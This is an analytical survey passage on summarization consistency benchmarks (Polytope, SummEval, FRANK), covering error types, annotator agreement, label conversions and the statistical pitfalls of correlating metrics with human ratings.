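In the SummaC benchmark, only 6.6 percent of the summaries from Polytope are labeled consistent, a smaller share than for XSumFaith. However, most of the summaries labeled inconsistent contain only claims that their articles support. Polytope was designed to grade the overall quality of summaries, and Laban and colleagues also counted summaries as inconsistent if they had been marked for irrelevant or missing content.

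Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, compared ten summarizers on 150 CNN/DM articles, which gave 1,500 summaries. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who wrote the 2021 survey of factual inconsistency.) Four of the systems only copy sentences. Lead-3 takes the first three sentences of the article, TextRank picks sentences that resemble many others in it, and SummaRuNNer and BertSumExt are neural networks that learn which sentences to pick. The other six write their own text:

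- a plain sequence-to-sequence network, which has no mechanism for copying words
- the pointer-generator
- the pointer-generator with coverage, which keeps track of the parts of the article it has already used so that it repeats itself less
- Bottom-Up, which first selects fragments of the article and then copies only from those
- BertSumExtAbs, which builds on BERT
- BART

### What the annotators marked

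Annotators saw the article and the summary side by side. They marked each faulty stretch of words and assigned it one of eight error types, five under "accuracy" and three under "fluency". The totals below add up the counts that Huang and colleagues report for each system.

| Group | Error type | Meaning | All ten systems | Lead-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Addition | Unnecessary or irrelevant material from the article | 1,809 | 329 |
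| Accuracy | Omission | A key point is missing | 2,369 | 196 |
| Accuracy | Intrinsic inaccuracy | Material from the article is misrepresented | 411 | 0 |
| Accuracy | Extrinsic inaccuracy | Content that is not in the article and is false | 46 | 0 |
| Accuracy | Positive-negative aspect | A positive statement becomes negative, or the reverse | 6 | 0 |
| Fluency | Duplication | Needless repetition | 303 | 17 |
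| Fluency | Word form | Wrong tense, agreement or similar | 2 | 0 |
| Fluency | Word order | Parts of a sentence in the wrong order | 0 | 0 |

Only the two inaccuracy types and the positive-negative type concern consistency, and together they make up 463 of the 4,641 accuracy marks, or 10 percent. Polytope uses "addition" to mean copying something unimportant from the article, and it classes added facts that aren't in the article as extrinsic inaccuracy.

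Huang and colleagues adapted this grouping from the Multidimensional Quality Metric, a framework for assessing translations. Omission and addition count as accuracy errors in that framework because a translator who drops or inserts a sentence has misreported the original. A summarizer, however, has to drop most of the article, and can choose poorly what to keep without being unfaithful.

A typical intrinsic inaccuracy mixes up two facts. One article reports a survey in which 12 percent of the men who wash their own cars said they did so regularly, and 5 percent of the people surveyed had ever asked their children to wash the car. BertSumExtAbs generated a summary stating that 12 percent had asked their children. Huang and colleagues illustrate the positive-negative type with "push a button" turning into "don't push a button".

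Polytope defines an extrinsic inaccuracy more narrowly than XSumFaith does, because the content has to be false as well as absent from the article. The annotators may not have followed this definition. They also graded 150 human-written summaries, and they took points off one for saying "on Wednesday" where the article had "on April 1", even though a calendar could confirm the day. This uncertainty hardly affects the machine-written summaries, which have only 46 extrinsic marks, 42 of them from the plain sequence-to-sequence network. With so few marks, Polytope is nearly as weak a test of invented facts as FactCC.

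### Severity and the quality score

The annotators also recorded which part of the sentence was wrong, choosing from eight labels such as subject, predicate, number or time, and whole sentence. A spreadsheet, rather than the annotators, assigned each error's severity by looking up its type and the part of the sentence affected. For example, misstating a number or leaving out an important sentence is critical, copying an irrelevant sentence is major, and errors in small words such as prepositions are minor.

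The quality score subtracts a penalty for each error and divides by the length of the summary:

score = 100 × (1 − (0.5·minor + 2.5·major + 5·critical) / words)

Here minor, major and critical are the numbers of errors at each level. Huang and colleagues give only the ratio of the penalties, 1:5:10, but the values in the formula reproduce their published scores.

One 84-word summary by SummaRuNNer covers a CNN story about an alarming discovery on a Tokyo rooftop. The annotator marked six additions: "Tokyo" and "CNN" from the dateline, the adjectives "bizarre" and "alarming", and two longer passages, one about where the discovery was made. All six are major, so the penalty is 6 × 2.5 = 15 points, which is divided by the 84 words and lowers the score from 100 to 82.1. Every marked word comes from the article, so a consistency detector should pass this summary.

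Huang and colleagues used the score to measure how good the summarizers were. BART came first with 89.4, and the plain sequence-to-sequence network came last with 36.6. Lead-3 came fourth with 82.0, ahead of every system that writes its own text except BART. But a summary could score low because its sentences were badly chosen or because it made false claims, so the score is a poor substitute for a consistency label.

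### How many people labelled each summary

Later papers describe Polytope's annotation differently. Laban and colleagues say that one annotator labelled each summary. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the AggreFact collection, lists "3 trained annotators". It gives the same description for XSumFaith, where three people did mark every summary.

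According to the appendix to the Polytope paper, Huang and colleagues hired three annotators with a background in linguistics, tested them, and ran two pilot rounds. Each annotator then took 50 of the articles, with all ten summaries of each, and afterwards they cross-checked the work. Each summary therefore had only one main annotator. The cross-check probably caught some mistakes, but it did not produce the independent labels needed to calculate a kappa.

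Huang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between annotators on 20 documents. The correlation is probably between quality scores, and additions and omissions account for 84 percent of all marks. Two annotators could therefore agree closely on additions and omissions but disagree about which summaries misreport the article. They could even choose different error types and arrive at the same score, since omitting a key sentence and getting a number wrong carry the same penalty. A correlation also ignores any constant difference, such as one annotator always scoring five points lower than another.

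The inaccuracy marks have some indirect support. The pointer-generator has 14 of them and the version with coverage has 16, so at most about one in nine of their summaries misreports the article. This is in line with the 8 percent that Falke and colleagues found for the pointer-generator.

### Faithful copies labelled inconsistent

Counting every accuracy error as an inconsistency would make Lead-3 look inconsistent, although it only copies an article's first three sentences. Annotators marked 525 additions and omissions in its 150 summaries, an average of 3.5 each, but no inaccuracies. If Lead-3 summarized the museum article about the burst pipe, it would leave out only the reopening on Friday, and an annotator who considered the reopening a key point would mark an omission. Copied sentences can mislead out of context, but the annotators marked no inaccuracies in the summaries from any of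 the four copying systems.

Laban and colleagues labelled a summary inconsistent if it had any of the five accuracy errors, and they ignored fluency errors. This rule conflicts with their own description of the task as finding content that the article does not support. It also leaves very few consistent summaries, because even good ones usually miss something or include something unnecessary. The annotators found only 10 of SummaRuNNer's 150 summaries free of any errors.

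Two later teams changed the labels. Fabbri and colleagues counted summaries with only additions or omissions as consistent, reasoning that these were mostly copied from the article. Tang and colleagues did the same for additions, omissions and duplications. The two rules should give the same labels, since duplication had never counted as an inconsistency in the SummaC version. Under both, a summary is inconsistent only if it has an intrinsic, extrinsic or positive-negative error.

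| Version of the labels | Errors that make a summary inconsistent | Consistent summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | All five accuracy types | 6.6 |
| Fabbri and colleagues | Intrinsic, extrinsic, positive-negative | 87.2 |
| Tang and colleagues | Intrinsic, extrinsic, positive-negative | Not reported |

The 87.2 percent is for the validation set, so about 553 of its 634 summaries are consistent and 81 are inconsistent. If the 6.6 percent also holds for this half of the data, only about 42 summaries were consistent under the original labels, and the new rule changed the label of roughly 510.

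### Why scores on the two versions are not comparable

Balanced accuracy can't account for a change like this. It gives both classes equal weight, but the relabelling changed which summaries belong to each class. The original labels cover any fault of content, while the new ones cover only misreporting of the article.

A detector that makes no mistakes under the new labels would correctly pass all 42 summaries originally labelled consistent. But it would flag only 81 of the 592 originally labelled inconsistent, or 14 percent, because the rest don't misreport the article. Its balanced accuracy on the original labels would be about 57, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. A metric can score higher than this detector on those labels only by responding to something besides consistency, such as poor coverage of the article.

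The published results fit this. Among five metrics that Laban et al. and Fabbri et al. both tested, QuestEval fell from first place to last after the relabelling. QuestEval also checks whether the summary covers the article. The simpler SummaC metric rose from 62.0 to 81.5. These changes don't mean that either metric got better or worse.

The new labels are clearly better for testing consistency, but a large share of the inconsistent summaries probably comes from one system, the plain sequence-to-sequence network, which accounts for 349 of the 463 marks that still count. It is hard to be sure because the converted dataset has only 1,268 of the original 1,500 summaries. The breakdown by Tang and colleagues suggests that 82 of the missing summaries are BART's and 150 come from older systems. The sequence-to-sequence network is almost certainly still included, because the other systems' 114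 marks are too few to account for the roughly 160 inconsistent summaries in the two halves together.

A detector can therefore do well on relabelled Polytope by recognizing the output of one weak summarizer that was already outdated in 2020. BART's summaries contain almost no errors to detect. Annotators marked a total of two inaccuracies across the 150 BART summaries, only 34 of which are in the test set.

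Balanced accuracy is also noisy on both versions, because each has one small class. Misclassifying a single consistent summary lowers the score by about 1.2 points on the original labels, and misclassifying a single inconsistent summary lowers it by about 0.6 points on the new ones.

### Which version later papers use

The original labels stayed in use after both corrections. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, tested a new metric on the SummaC benchmark and took most of their comparison scores from Laban and colleagues, so their Polytope results depend on the old rule. They warn that the labels may be less convincing than those of other datasets because only one person annotated each summary. They do not mention a bigger problem, which is how the labels treat additions and omissions. Their table gives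 ChatGPT a score of 56.9 on Polytope, almost exactly what the perfect detector would get, so although ChatGPT was not perfect, this low score is no evidence that it was bad at checking consistency.

The old labels probably remain in use partly because they are easy to get. Laban and colleagues distribute their benchmark with software that downloads each dataset as a ready-made yes-or-no test, so a researcher who uses it may never see the eight error types. Papers that build on AggreFact use the corrected labels. When a paper does not name its version, readers can identify it from the share of consistent summaries, or from a QuestEval score of 70.3, which comes from the original labels.

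## SummEval: five-point ratings of consistency

Polytope's labels misled researchers because they mixed false claims with badly chosen content. SummEval has separate ratings for the two. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, picked 100 CNN/DM articles at random and had people rate machine-written summaries of them from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- coherence, or whether the sentences build into an organized whole
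- consistency, or whether the article supports every statement
- fluency, or whether each sentence is well formed
- relevance, or whether the summary keeps to the important content

SummEval rates consistency separately from relevance, so a system's poor choice of content does not lower its consistency score. Lead-3, for example, averages 4.98 for consistency and 4.14 for relevance. Fabbri led both SummEval and the later QAFactEval paper.

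### Experts and crowd workers

Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary. Two of the experts had published conference papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. Tang and colleagues list all three experts as SummEval authors. This is probably right, since Fabbri and Kryściński worked on both papers.

In the first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. In a second round, the experts rechecked summaries where two of their ratings differed by more than two points. If two of the three ratings were within a point of each other, only the third expert rechecked the summary. Otherwise, all three did. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71.

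The experts could see each other's first-round ratings while they did this. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that seeing them could pull ratings towards the average, and they encouraged the experts to stay critical. The 0.71 is therefore not comparable with agreement between people who work independently.

It also covers all four qualities, and agreement seems to be higher on consistency than on the other three. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared each expert's ratings with the median of the other two. For the first two experts, alpha was 0.76 on consistency and between 0.38 and 0.67 on the other qualities.

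The crowd's ratings had almost no relation to the experts'. When Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's ratings for every summary, the correlation between the groups was close to 0. Three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace show how the groups differed:

| Summary | Consistency: experts | Consistency: crowd | Fluency: experts | Fluency: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
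| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but repeats words ("camera camera camera") | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The crowd gave the accurate but repetitive summary a lower consistency rating than the false one. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that crowd workers based all four ratings on their overall impression of a summary. That would explain why the workers' ratings agreed moderately well but did not measure consistency.

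For consistency alone, Haldar and colleagues calculated an alpha of −0.35 between the crowd's median rating and the experts'. Alpha can be negative just because two groups use different parts of the scale. The crowd's most common rating was 4 for every quality, while the experts gave most summaries a 5 for consistency.

Falke and colleagues got much better results from crowd workers, who only had to decide whether a sentence was correct. The five-point scale may have been part of the difficulty. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) reports that crowd ratings were more reliable on a ten-point scale than on a five-point one.

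Researchers who test metrics on SummEval usually leave the crowd ratings out, as Son, Park and colleagues (2022) note in *HaRiM+*.

### 16, 17 or 23 systems

Papers disagree about how big SummEval is. The largest figure, 23, is the number of papers whose summarizers' output Fabbri and colleagues collected. Laban and colleagues give 23 as the number of summarizers in their version, but *WIDAR* (Jain, Mavi and colleagues, 2022) correctly distinguishes the 23 systems collected from the 16 that people rated.

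It is less clear whether people rated 16 or 17 systems. The SummEval paper reports 16, and its total of 12,800 annotations fits 1,600 summaries with eight raters each. But its table of ratings lists 17 systems, including two versions of PEGASUS. Its correlations on consistency also differ by multiples of 2/136, which fits 17 systems because they form 136 pairs.

The counts probably differ because there are two versions of the data. *summ eval* (2020), the page for the accompanying software, describes 16 models and 1,600 summaries, but according to an update note, the rating file now includes "all models from paper". The extra 100 summaries probably come from the second version of PEGASUS. Laban and colleagues use 1,700 summaries, as do Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, while Haldar and colleagues and *TRUE* use 1,600. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a study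 of language-model judges, uses only 700, from seven systems.

### What a single number leaves out

A consistency rating is one number for a whole summary, so it doesn't record where an error is or what kind it is. The palace summary rated 2.0 has at least two problems. Besides the manhole cover, it names the tourist who filmed the incident and then says "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to be the one who fell. The rating doesn't show how much each problem lowered it. Researchers also can't use SummEval to test whether a detector identifies which words are wrong. But a rating of the whole summary can reflect errors such as the misleading "he", unlike FactCC's labels for isolated sentences.

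The ratings also don't show the number of errors. The definition of consistency does not say what separates a 4 from a 3, so one expert might give a 4 for a single wrong date and another might give a 3. Two small slips could get the same rating as one. When Haldar and colleagues asked language models to rate the summaries, they wrote their own description of each level, in which a 4 allows one minor imprecision that isn't a factual error, a 3 means one clear error, and a 2 means several.

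The rating also does not separate false claims from unrelated text. The human-written summaries averaged 4.47 for consistency, lower than 14 of the 17 systems. Fabbri and colleagues found that many of these summaries contained links and teasers for other articles, such as "click here for the latest manchester united news", which the experts treated as hallucinations.

### Turning three ratings into a label

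To use SummEval as a yes-or-no test, Laban and colleagues call a summary consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. If the ratings are 5, 5 and 4, the summary is inconsistent. Researchers who use the average or the median see the same summary quite differently:

| Expert ratings | Average | Median | Label under the all-fives rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5 | Consistent |
| 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 5 | Inconsistent |
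| 5, 5, 1 | 3.67 | 5 | Inconsistent |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1 | Inconsistent |

The last row is a real football summary. It names the pundit Paul Merson as the substitute instead of the player Andros Townsend, and it reports a goal in a match that ended 0–0. The rule gives it the same label as a summary that one expert thought nearly perfect.

A strict rule makes sense if a consistent summary is one with no unsupported statements, but a 4 may not mean that an expert found one. Under the levels that Haldar and colleagues wrote, a summary rated 5, 5 and 4 contains no factual error. A lone 3 or 4 beside two 5s decides the label, and nobody had to check it again because the second round of expert ratings targeted gaps of more than two points.

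It is also unclear whether the SummaC data follows the rule. *TRUE* states the same rule and reports that 81.6 percent of its 1,600 summaries are consistent, which leaves about 294 inconsistent ones. Laban and colleagues report 90.6 percent, or about 160 inconsistent summaries out of 1,700. Adding 100 summaries can't reduce the number of inconsistent ones. Perhaps the SummaC version needs only two of the three experts to give a 5, in which case a summary rated 5, 5 and 4 would be consistent in SummaC and inconsistent in *TRUE*.

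### Correlation or classification

Fabbri and colleagues did not design SummEval as a yes-or-no test. They ranked the systems by their average expert rating, ranked them again by each metric's score, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and reversed ones score −1.

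On consistency, the best metric was a version of ROUGE that counts shared three-word sequences, which scored 0.71. The average length of the passages that a system copies from the article is barely a metric, but it scored 0.65, higher than nearly all the others. Systems that copied long passages made fewer mistakes, so a metric could rank these systems well without checking any facts.

Later papers often correlate scores for individual summaries instead. Jain and colleagues did this with the average expert rating of each of the 1,600 summaries, and found that word overlap with the article had a correlation of only 0.20 with consistency. System-level and summary-level results are therefore not comparable. Papers also use different correlation statistics. *AllSummedUp* (2025) notes that the SummEval paper uses Kendall's, QuestEval uses Pearson's, and G-Eval, an early language-model judge, uses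 Spearman's.

Studies of language-model judges still commonly compare the judges' scores with the experts' average or median. *AllSummedUp* uses Spearman's correlation, *Beyond Consensus* treats the average of the three expert ratings as the correct score, and Haldar and colleagues use the median.

*TRUE* argues for evaluating detectors as classifiers. A correlation across systems is weak evidence of how reliable a detector is on a single summary. Someone who wants to block inconsistent summaries needs to know how many the detector catches and how many consistent ones it blocks by mistake. *TRUE* therefore reports ROC-AUC, the chance that a metric scores a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one.

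### Why ratings bunched at 5 are a problem

In theory, correlation makes better use of the data because it keeps the difference between a 4 and a 1. In practice, most of the ratings are the same. With the *TRUE* figures, about 1,306 of the 1,600 summaries have a perfect consistency rating. The 1,600 summaries form about 1.28 million pairs:

| Pair | Share of all pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Both rated 5 by all experts | 67 |
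| One rated 5 by all experts, one lower | 30 |
| Both lower | 3 |

The experts' ratings don't rank the pairs in the first row, so a metric can't get them right or wrong. Nearly all the remaining pairs compare a perfect summary with an imperfect one, which is what a yes-or-no test does. For these pairs, the formula above gives

τ = 2 · AUC − 1

if the metric has no ties. The five-point scale adds information only in the last row, so a Kendall correlation over single summaries is mostly the ROC-AUC on a different scale.

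Many papers use another version, tau-b, which counts tied pairs in its denominator. If two-thirds of the pairs are tied in the human ratings and a metric never gives two summaries the same score, tau-b can't exceed about 0.58 (the square root of one-third), even if the metric ranks all the untied pairs correctly. Haldar and colleagues report a tau-b of 0.39 on consistency for Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. That score is better than it looks because the maximum is well below 1, especially since they use medians, which tie more often and lower the maximum further.

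The choice of statistic can change the conclusion. Gemma 3 agreed with the experts better on consistency than on any other quality when measured by alpha (0.65), but consistency came third of the four when measured by tau-b. The two statistics differ more sharply on fluency. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86 percent of summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would match them that often, while Gemma 3 matched them 13 percent of the time. Its alpha was −0.38 but its tau-b was 0.25, because it ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did but gave much lower ratings.

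Correlations across systems are fragile for a similar reason. Twelve of the 17 systems have average consistency ratings between 4.82 and 4.99. BART averages 4.94 and T5 averages 4.93. Each average comes from 300 ratings, so changing one expert's rating of one BART summary from 5 to 1 could have reversed their order.

Two weak systems account for about 60 percent of the points the experts deducted for consistency. One is Improve-abs (3.27), whose makers rewarded it for using new wording. The other is GPT-2 (3.40), an early language model tested without training on the task. A metric that gives these two systems low scores already explains much of the variation in the ratings.

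*ReFeR* (2024), which introduces a system of several language-model judges, rejects SummEval as a suitable test for this reason. It argues that small models can get high correlations by giving nearly every summary a high score, as the experts did. A judge that always gave the same score would have no correlation, but one that marked down only the obviously garbled summaries could do well. *ReFeR* would accept a sample with evenly spread ratings, but it would be small because only about 294 summaries have less than perfect consistency ratings. Classifying summaries as perfect or imperfect, with equal weight for each class, uses all the summaries and stops the perfect ones from dominating the score, but it still depends on the same few hundred imperfect summaries.

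## FRANK: seven kinds of factual error, marked by crowd workers

FRANK labels the kinds of factual error in a summary, whereas a low SummEval rating shows only that an expert found something wrong. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had crowd workers check 2,250 summaries sentence by sentence and sort the errors into seven types. They also showed that mixing summaries from different collections and systems can make a metric look better than it is.

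FRANK uses 250 articles each from CNN/DM and XSum. The CNN/DM summaries come from five systems: a plain sequence-to-sequence network, the pointer-generator, Bottom-Up, BertSum and BART. For XSum, FRANK reuses the output of the four XSumFaith systems.

### The seven types

The error types draw on two theories from linguistics. Frame semantics divides a statement into an event or relation (the predicate), the participants it needs, and circumstances such as time and place. Discourse analysis covers how statements connect.

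Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate the error types with a short text about vaccines. In the text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, then identify possible vaccines, and finally show successful trials. Scientists say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although trials have started.

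| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The event or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019 |
| Entity | A main participant or its attributes | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | The time, place, manner or similar | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | After a sentence about the approval: "They say" a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year |
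| Discourse link | The order of events or the logic connecting them | Scientists have to show successful trials, then sequence the DNA |
| Out of article | The article does not contain the information | China has started trials of the COVID-19 vaccine |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

The coreference example would be correct if it said "scientists" instead of "they". FRANK counts it as an error because a reader of the summary can't tell who "they" are. Garbled sentences count as errors because nobody can check a meaningless claim against the article, but minor grammatical slips are acceptable.

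Some types are hard to tell apart. In the circumstance example, the wrong year, 2014, appears in the article as the year of the outbreak. If the summary had said 2017, an annotator could reasonably have called it either a wrong circumstance or information from outside the article. Workers could also choose "other", but they did so for only about 1 percent of errors.

### How the workers marked sentences

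Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each sentence, which they saw highlighted in its summary next to the article. They first decided whether the sentence was factual, meaning consistent with the article. If it was not, they chose one or more error types. In a pilot study, Pagnoni and colleagues had workers rate whole summaries, as in SummEval, but the workers agreed with each other less.

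New workers took a tutorial and then had to score at least 85 percent on a test that included every error type. While annotating, they also had to pick out which of three names did not appear in each article, and some summaries ended with a planted sentence containing an error, such as a scrambled sentence or one from another article. Pagnoni and colleagues blocked anyone who failed the name test or got fewer than half of the planted sentences right. They paid 50 percent more than the average American minimum wage, plus bonuses for good work. They had to block 30 percent of workers when they offered no bonuses and fewer than 10 percent when they did.

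### Agreement on errors and on their types

| Judgement | Who was compared | Sentences | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual or not | The three workers | All 4,942 | 0.58 |
| Type of error | The three workers | Those that all three called wrong | 0.39 |
| Factual or not | The majority of workers and one expert | 201 | 0.86 |

Pagnoni and colleagues also report that 91 percent of workers agreed with the majority on whether a sentence was factual. That is weaker agreement than it sounds, because with three workers and two possible answers, at least two must always agree. The figure implies that one worker disagreed with the other two on about 27 percent of sentences.

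The 0.86 is better than the 0.65 that Falke and colleagues achieved with three workers and the 0.74 they achieved with nine. Selecting workers carefully probably helped, though the summaries differed too. The comparison also depends on a single expert and few articles. Pagnoni and colleagues say the 201 sentences come from 20 summaries, but they probably mean all the summaries of 20 articles, since 20 summaries would have only about 40 sentences.

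Workers agreed much less on the type of error, even though Pagnoni and colleagues measured this only on sentences that all three workers had rejected. FRANK's error types are therefore less reliable than its yes-or-no labels. Coreference errors were especially easy to miss. When two workers marked one and the third disagreed, the third had found no error at all 70 percent of the time. Pagnoni and colleagues suspect that people who have just read the article know who "they" refers to and don't notice that the summary leaves this unclear. Workers also often confused predicate and circumstance errors with out-of-article errors.

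### Error rates in the two collections

A summary counts as wrong if most of its annotators found an error in at least one sentence. By this rule, 43 percent of the CNN/DM summaries and 92 percent of the XSum summaries are wrong.

| Collection | System | Summaries with an error (%) | Most common types (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | Sequence-to-sequence | 74.8 | Entity 46, grammatical 24 |
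| CNN/DM | Pointer-generator | 26.5 | Entity 46, coreference 39 |
| CNN/DM | Bottom-Up | 62.6 | Entity 56, grammatical 21 |
| CNN/DM | BertSum | 27.2 | Entity 37, coreference 23 |
| CNN/DM | BART | 23.8 | Coreference 33, entity 25 |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 96.9 | Out of article 34, entity 28 |
| XSum | TConvS2S | 89.8 | Out of article 45, entity 24 |
| XSum | TranS2S | 96.9 | Out of article 44, entity 32 |
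| XSum | BertS2S | 83.7 | Out of article 38, entity 25 |

Out-of-article errors make up 34 to 45 percent of the errors on XSum but only 4 to 17 percent on CNN/DM. Coreference and discourse link errors are almost absent from XSum because its summaries have only one sentence.

The pointer-generator's error rate on CNN/DM is about three times the 8 percent that Falke and colleagues found. This may be partly because FRANK counts more things as errors. Of this system's errors, 39 percent are coreference errors and 21 percent are grammatical. A system that copies whole sentences can easily copy a "he" without the sentence that names him. The XSum rates are also higher than those in XSumFaith, whose annotators followed different rules.

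Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that BertSum and BART make fewer errors within single statements but still have difficulty linking statements together. Their table only partly supports this, since the pointer-generator, an older system, has a larger share of coreference and link errors than BART. BART's percentages are also consistent with a total of only about 24 errors, in which case one error would change them by about four points.

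The table seems to cover only half the dataset. Every CNN/DM error rate corresponds to a whole number of summaries out of 147, and every XSum rate to a whole number out of 98. These group sizes also give exactly the 60 percent that Pagnoni and colleagues report for all systems together, whereas 250 articles from each collection would give 65 percent. The rates for the full dataset could differ somewhat.

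### How pooling can create a correlation

Each summary in FRANK has a human score from 0 to 1, the share of its sentences that are factual. Researchers can test a metric by correlating its scores with the human scores. But XSum summaries are more often wrong than CNN/DM summaries, and also more heavily reworded. A metric that only detects rewording will give XSum summaries lower scores, so it will seem to detect errors when the two datasets are combined.

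Here is an invented example with four summaries from each collection:

| Summary | Collection | Human score | Metric score | Human score minus collection mean | Metric score minus collection mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CNN/DM | 1 | 0.9 | +0.25 | +0.1 |
| B | CNN/DM | 1 | 0.8 | +0.25 | 0 |
| C | CNN/DM | 1 | 0.7 | +0.25 | −0.1 |
| D | CNN/DM | 0 | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0 |
| E | XSum | 0 | 0.3 | −0.25 | +0.1 |
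| F | XSum | 0 | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0 |
| G | XSum | 0 | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| H | XSum | 1 | 0.2 | +0.75 | 0 |

Within CNN/DM, the metric's average score is 0.8 for both consistent and inconsistent summaries. Within XSum, both averages are 0.2. The correlation is therefore 0 in each collection but 0.49 across all eight summaries. Yes-or-no tests have the same problem, since a threshold of 0.5 labels six of the eight summaries correctly just by separating the two collections.

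Pagnoni and colleagues remove this effect with a partial correlation. For a metric score M and a human score H, they subtract the mean of the group g that the summary belongs to, and correlate what is left:

ΔM = M − mean of M in g

ΔH = H − mean of H in g

partial correlation = corr(ΔM, ΔH)

In the example, the last two columns have a correlation of 0. Pagnoni and colleagues use nine groups, one for each system in each collection, because systems differ within a collection too. A metric that only detected the sequence-to-sequence network's clumsy style would score well on CNN/DM, since 75 percent of that network's summaries are wrong.

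### Correlations with and without the control

Pagnoni and colleagues use a graph of FEQA, a question-based metric, to show the problem. A line fitted to all the summaries slopes upward, but the lines for the individual systems are almost flat, and FEQA's partial correlation is 0.00.

They give no table of uncontrolled correlations, but later work provides some. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, ran several metrics on the whole of FRANK, and Fabbri and colleagues, in the QAFactEval paper, reported the two collections separately. These are Pearson correlations:

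| Metric | All of FRANK | CNN/DM only | XSum only |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| SummaC (trained version) | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| BARTScore | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.15 |

The two teams ran the metrics independently, so small differences mean little. But every pooled correlation is well above both separate ones, as in the invented example.

With the control for system and collection, Pagnoni and colleagues found much weaker correlations for the metrics available in 2021:

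| Metric | All data | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision, against the article) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Parse-based metric | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| OpenIE | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

OpenIE is a simple baseline that extracts statements such as "FDA – approved – vaccine" from both the article and the summary and matches them. BERTScore did best overall, but its correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in the human scores. The parse-based metric, by Goyal and Durrett, was at a disadvantage because its input was limited to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of article and summary combined, which often excluded the relevant passage.

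Training metrics on real errors, using human-labelled summaries, helped. *FactGraph* (2022) reports partial correlations on FRANK's test portion for two metrics trained this way: 0.35 for the one it introduces and 0.32 for FactCC+, a version of FactCC.

The controlled Spearman rank correlations are harder to trust. On XSum, FactCC has a Spearman correlation of 0.25 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.07. For OpenIE, they are −0.45 and 0.00. The control itself may cause these gaps. If most of a system's summaries score 0, subtracting the system's mean turns those zeros into the same negative number. This number differs between systems, so ranking the results partly sorts the summaries by system again.

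Suppose one system gets one summary in ten factually right and another gets two in ten. A metric passes the same number of summaries from each system, all of them factually wrong. Its partial Pearson correlation is −0.20, which reflects its poor performance, but its partial Spearman correlation, which uses ranks of the same numbers, is +0.22.

This may also affect results for language models. Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 rate summaries from 1 to 5. The ratings' partial Pearson correlations with overall factuality were all between −0.09 and 0.09. The only correlations above 0.3 were Spearman correlations for GPT-3.5 on predicate and circumstance errors. The corresponding Pearson correlations were 0.02 and 0.03.

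Song and colleagues got a correlation of 0.83 without the control, using a later GPT-4 model. The control may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts also differed. Song and colleagues asked for a reason and a verdict on each sentence, while Fu and colleagues asked for a single number with no explanation.

### Whether the control is too strict

Son and colleagues did not use partial correlation when they tested their own metric on FRANK, arguing that a metric is given only the text, not which system wrote it. But the text can reveal the system, for instance by how much it copies. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared metrics' scores on the SummEval summaries with the average length of the passages copied from the article. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with this length but only 0.36 with the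 human ratings. For the parse-based metric, the figures were 0.76 and 0.38.

Son and colleagues reported results for CNN/DM and XSum separately, which removes the largest part of the problem. They also tested a score that measures only copying, based on the share of four-word sequences in a summary that are not found in the article. On FRANK's CNN/DM summaries, this score had a Kendall correlation of 0.28, higher than the 0.21 for QAGS. On XSum, its correlation was only 0.02.

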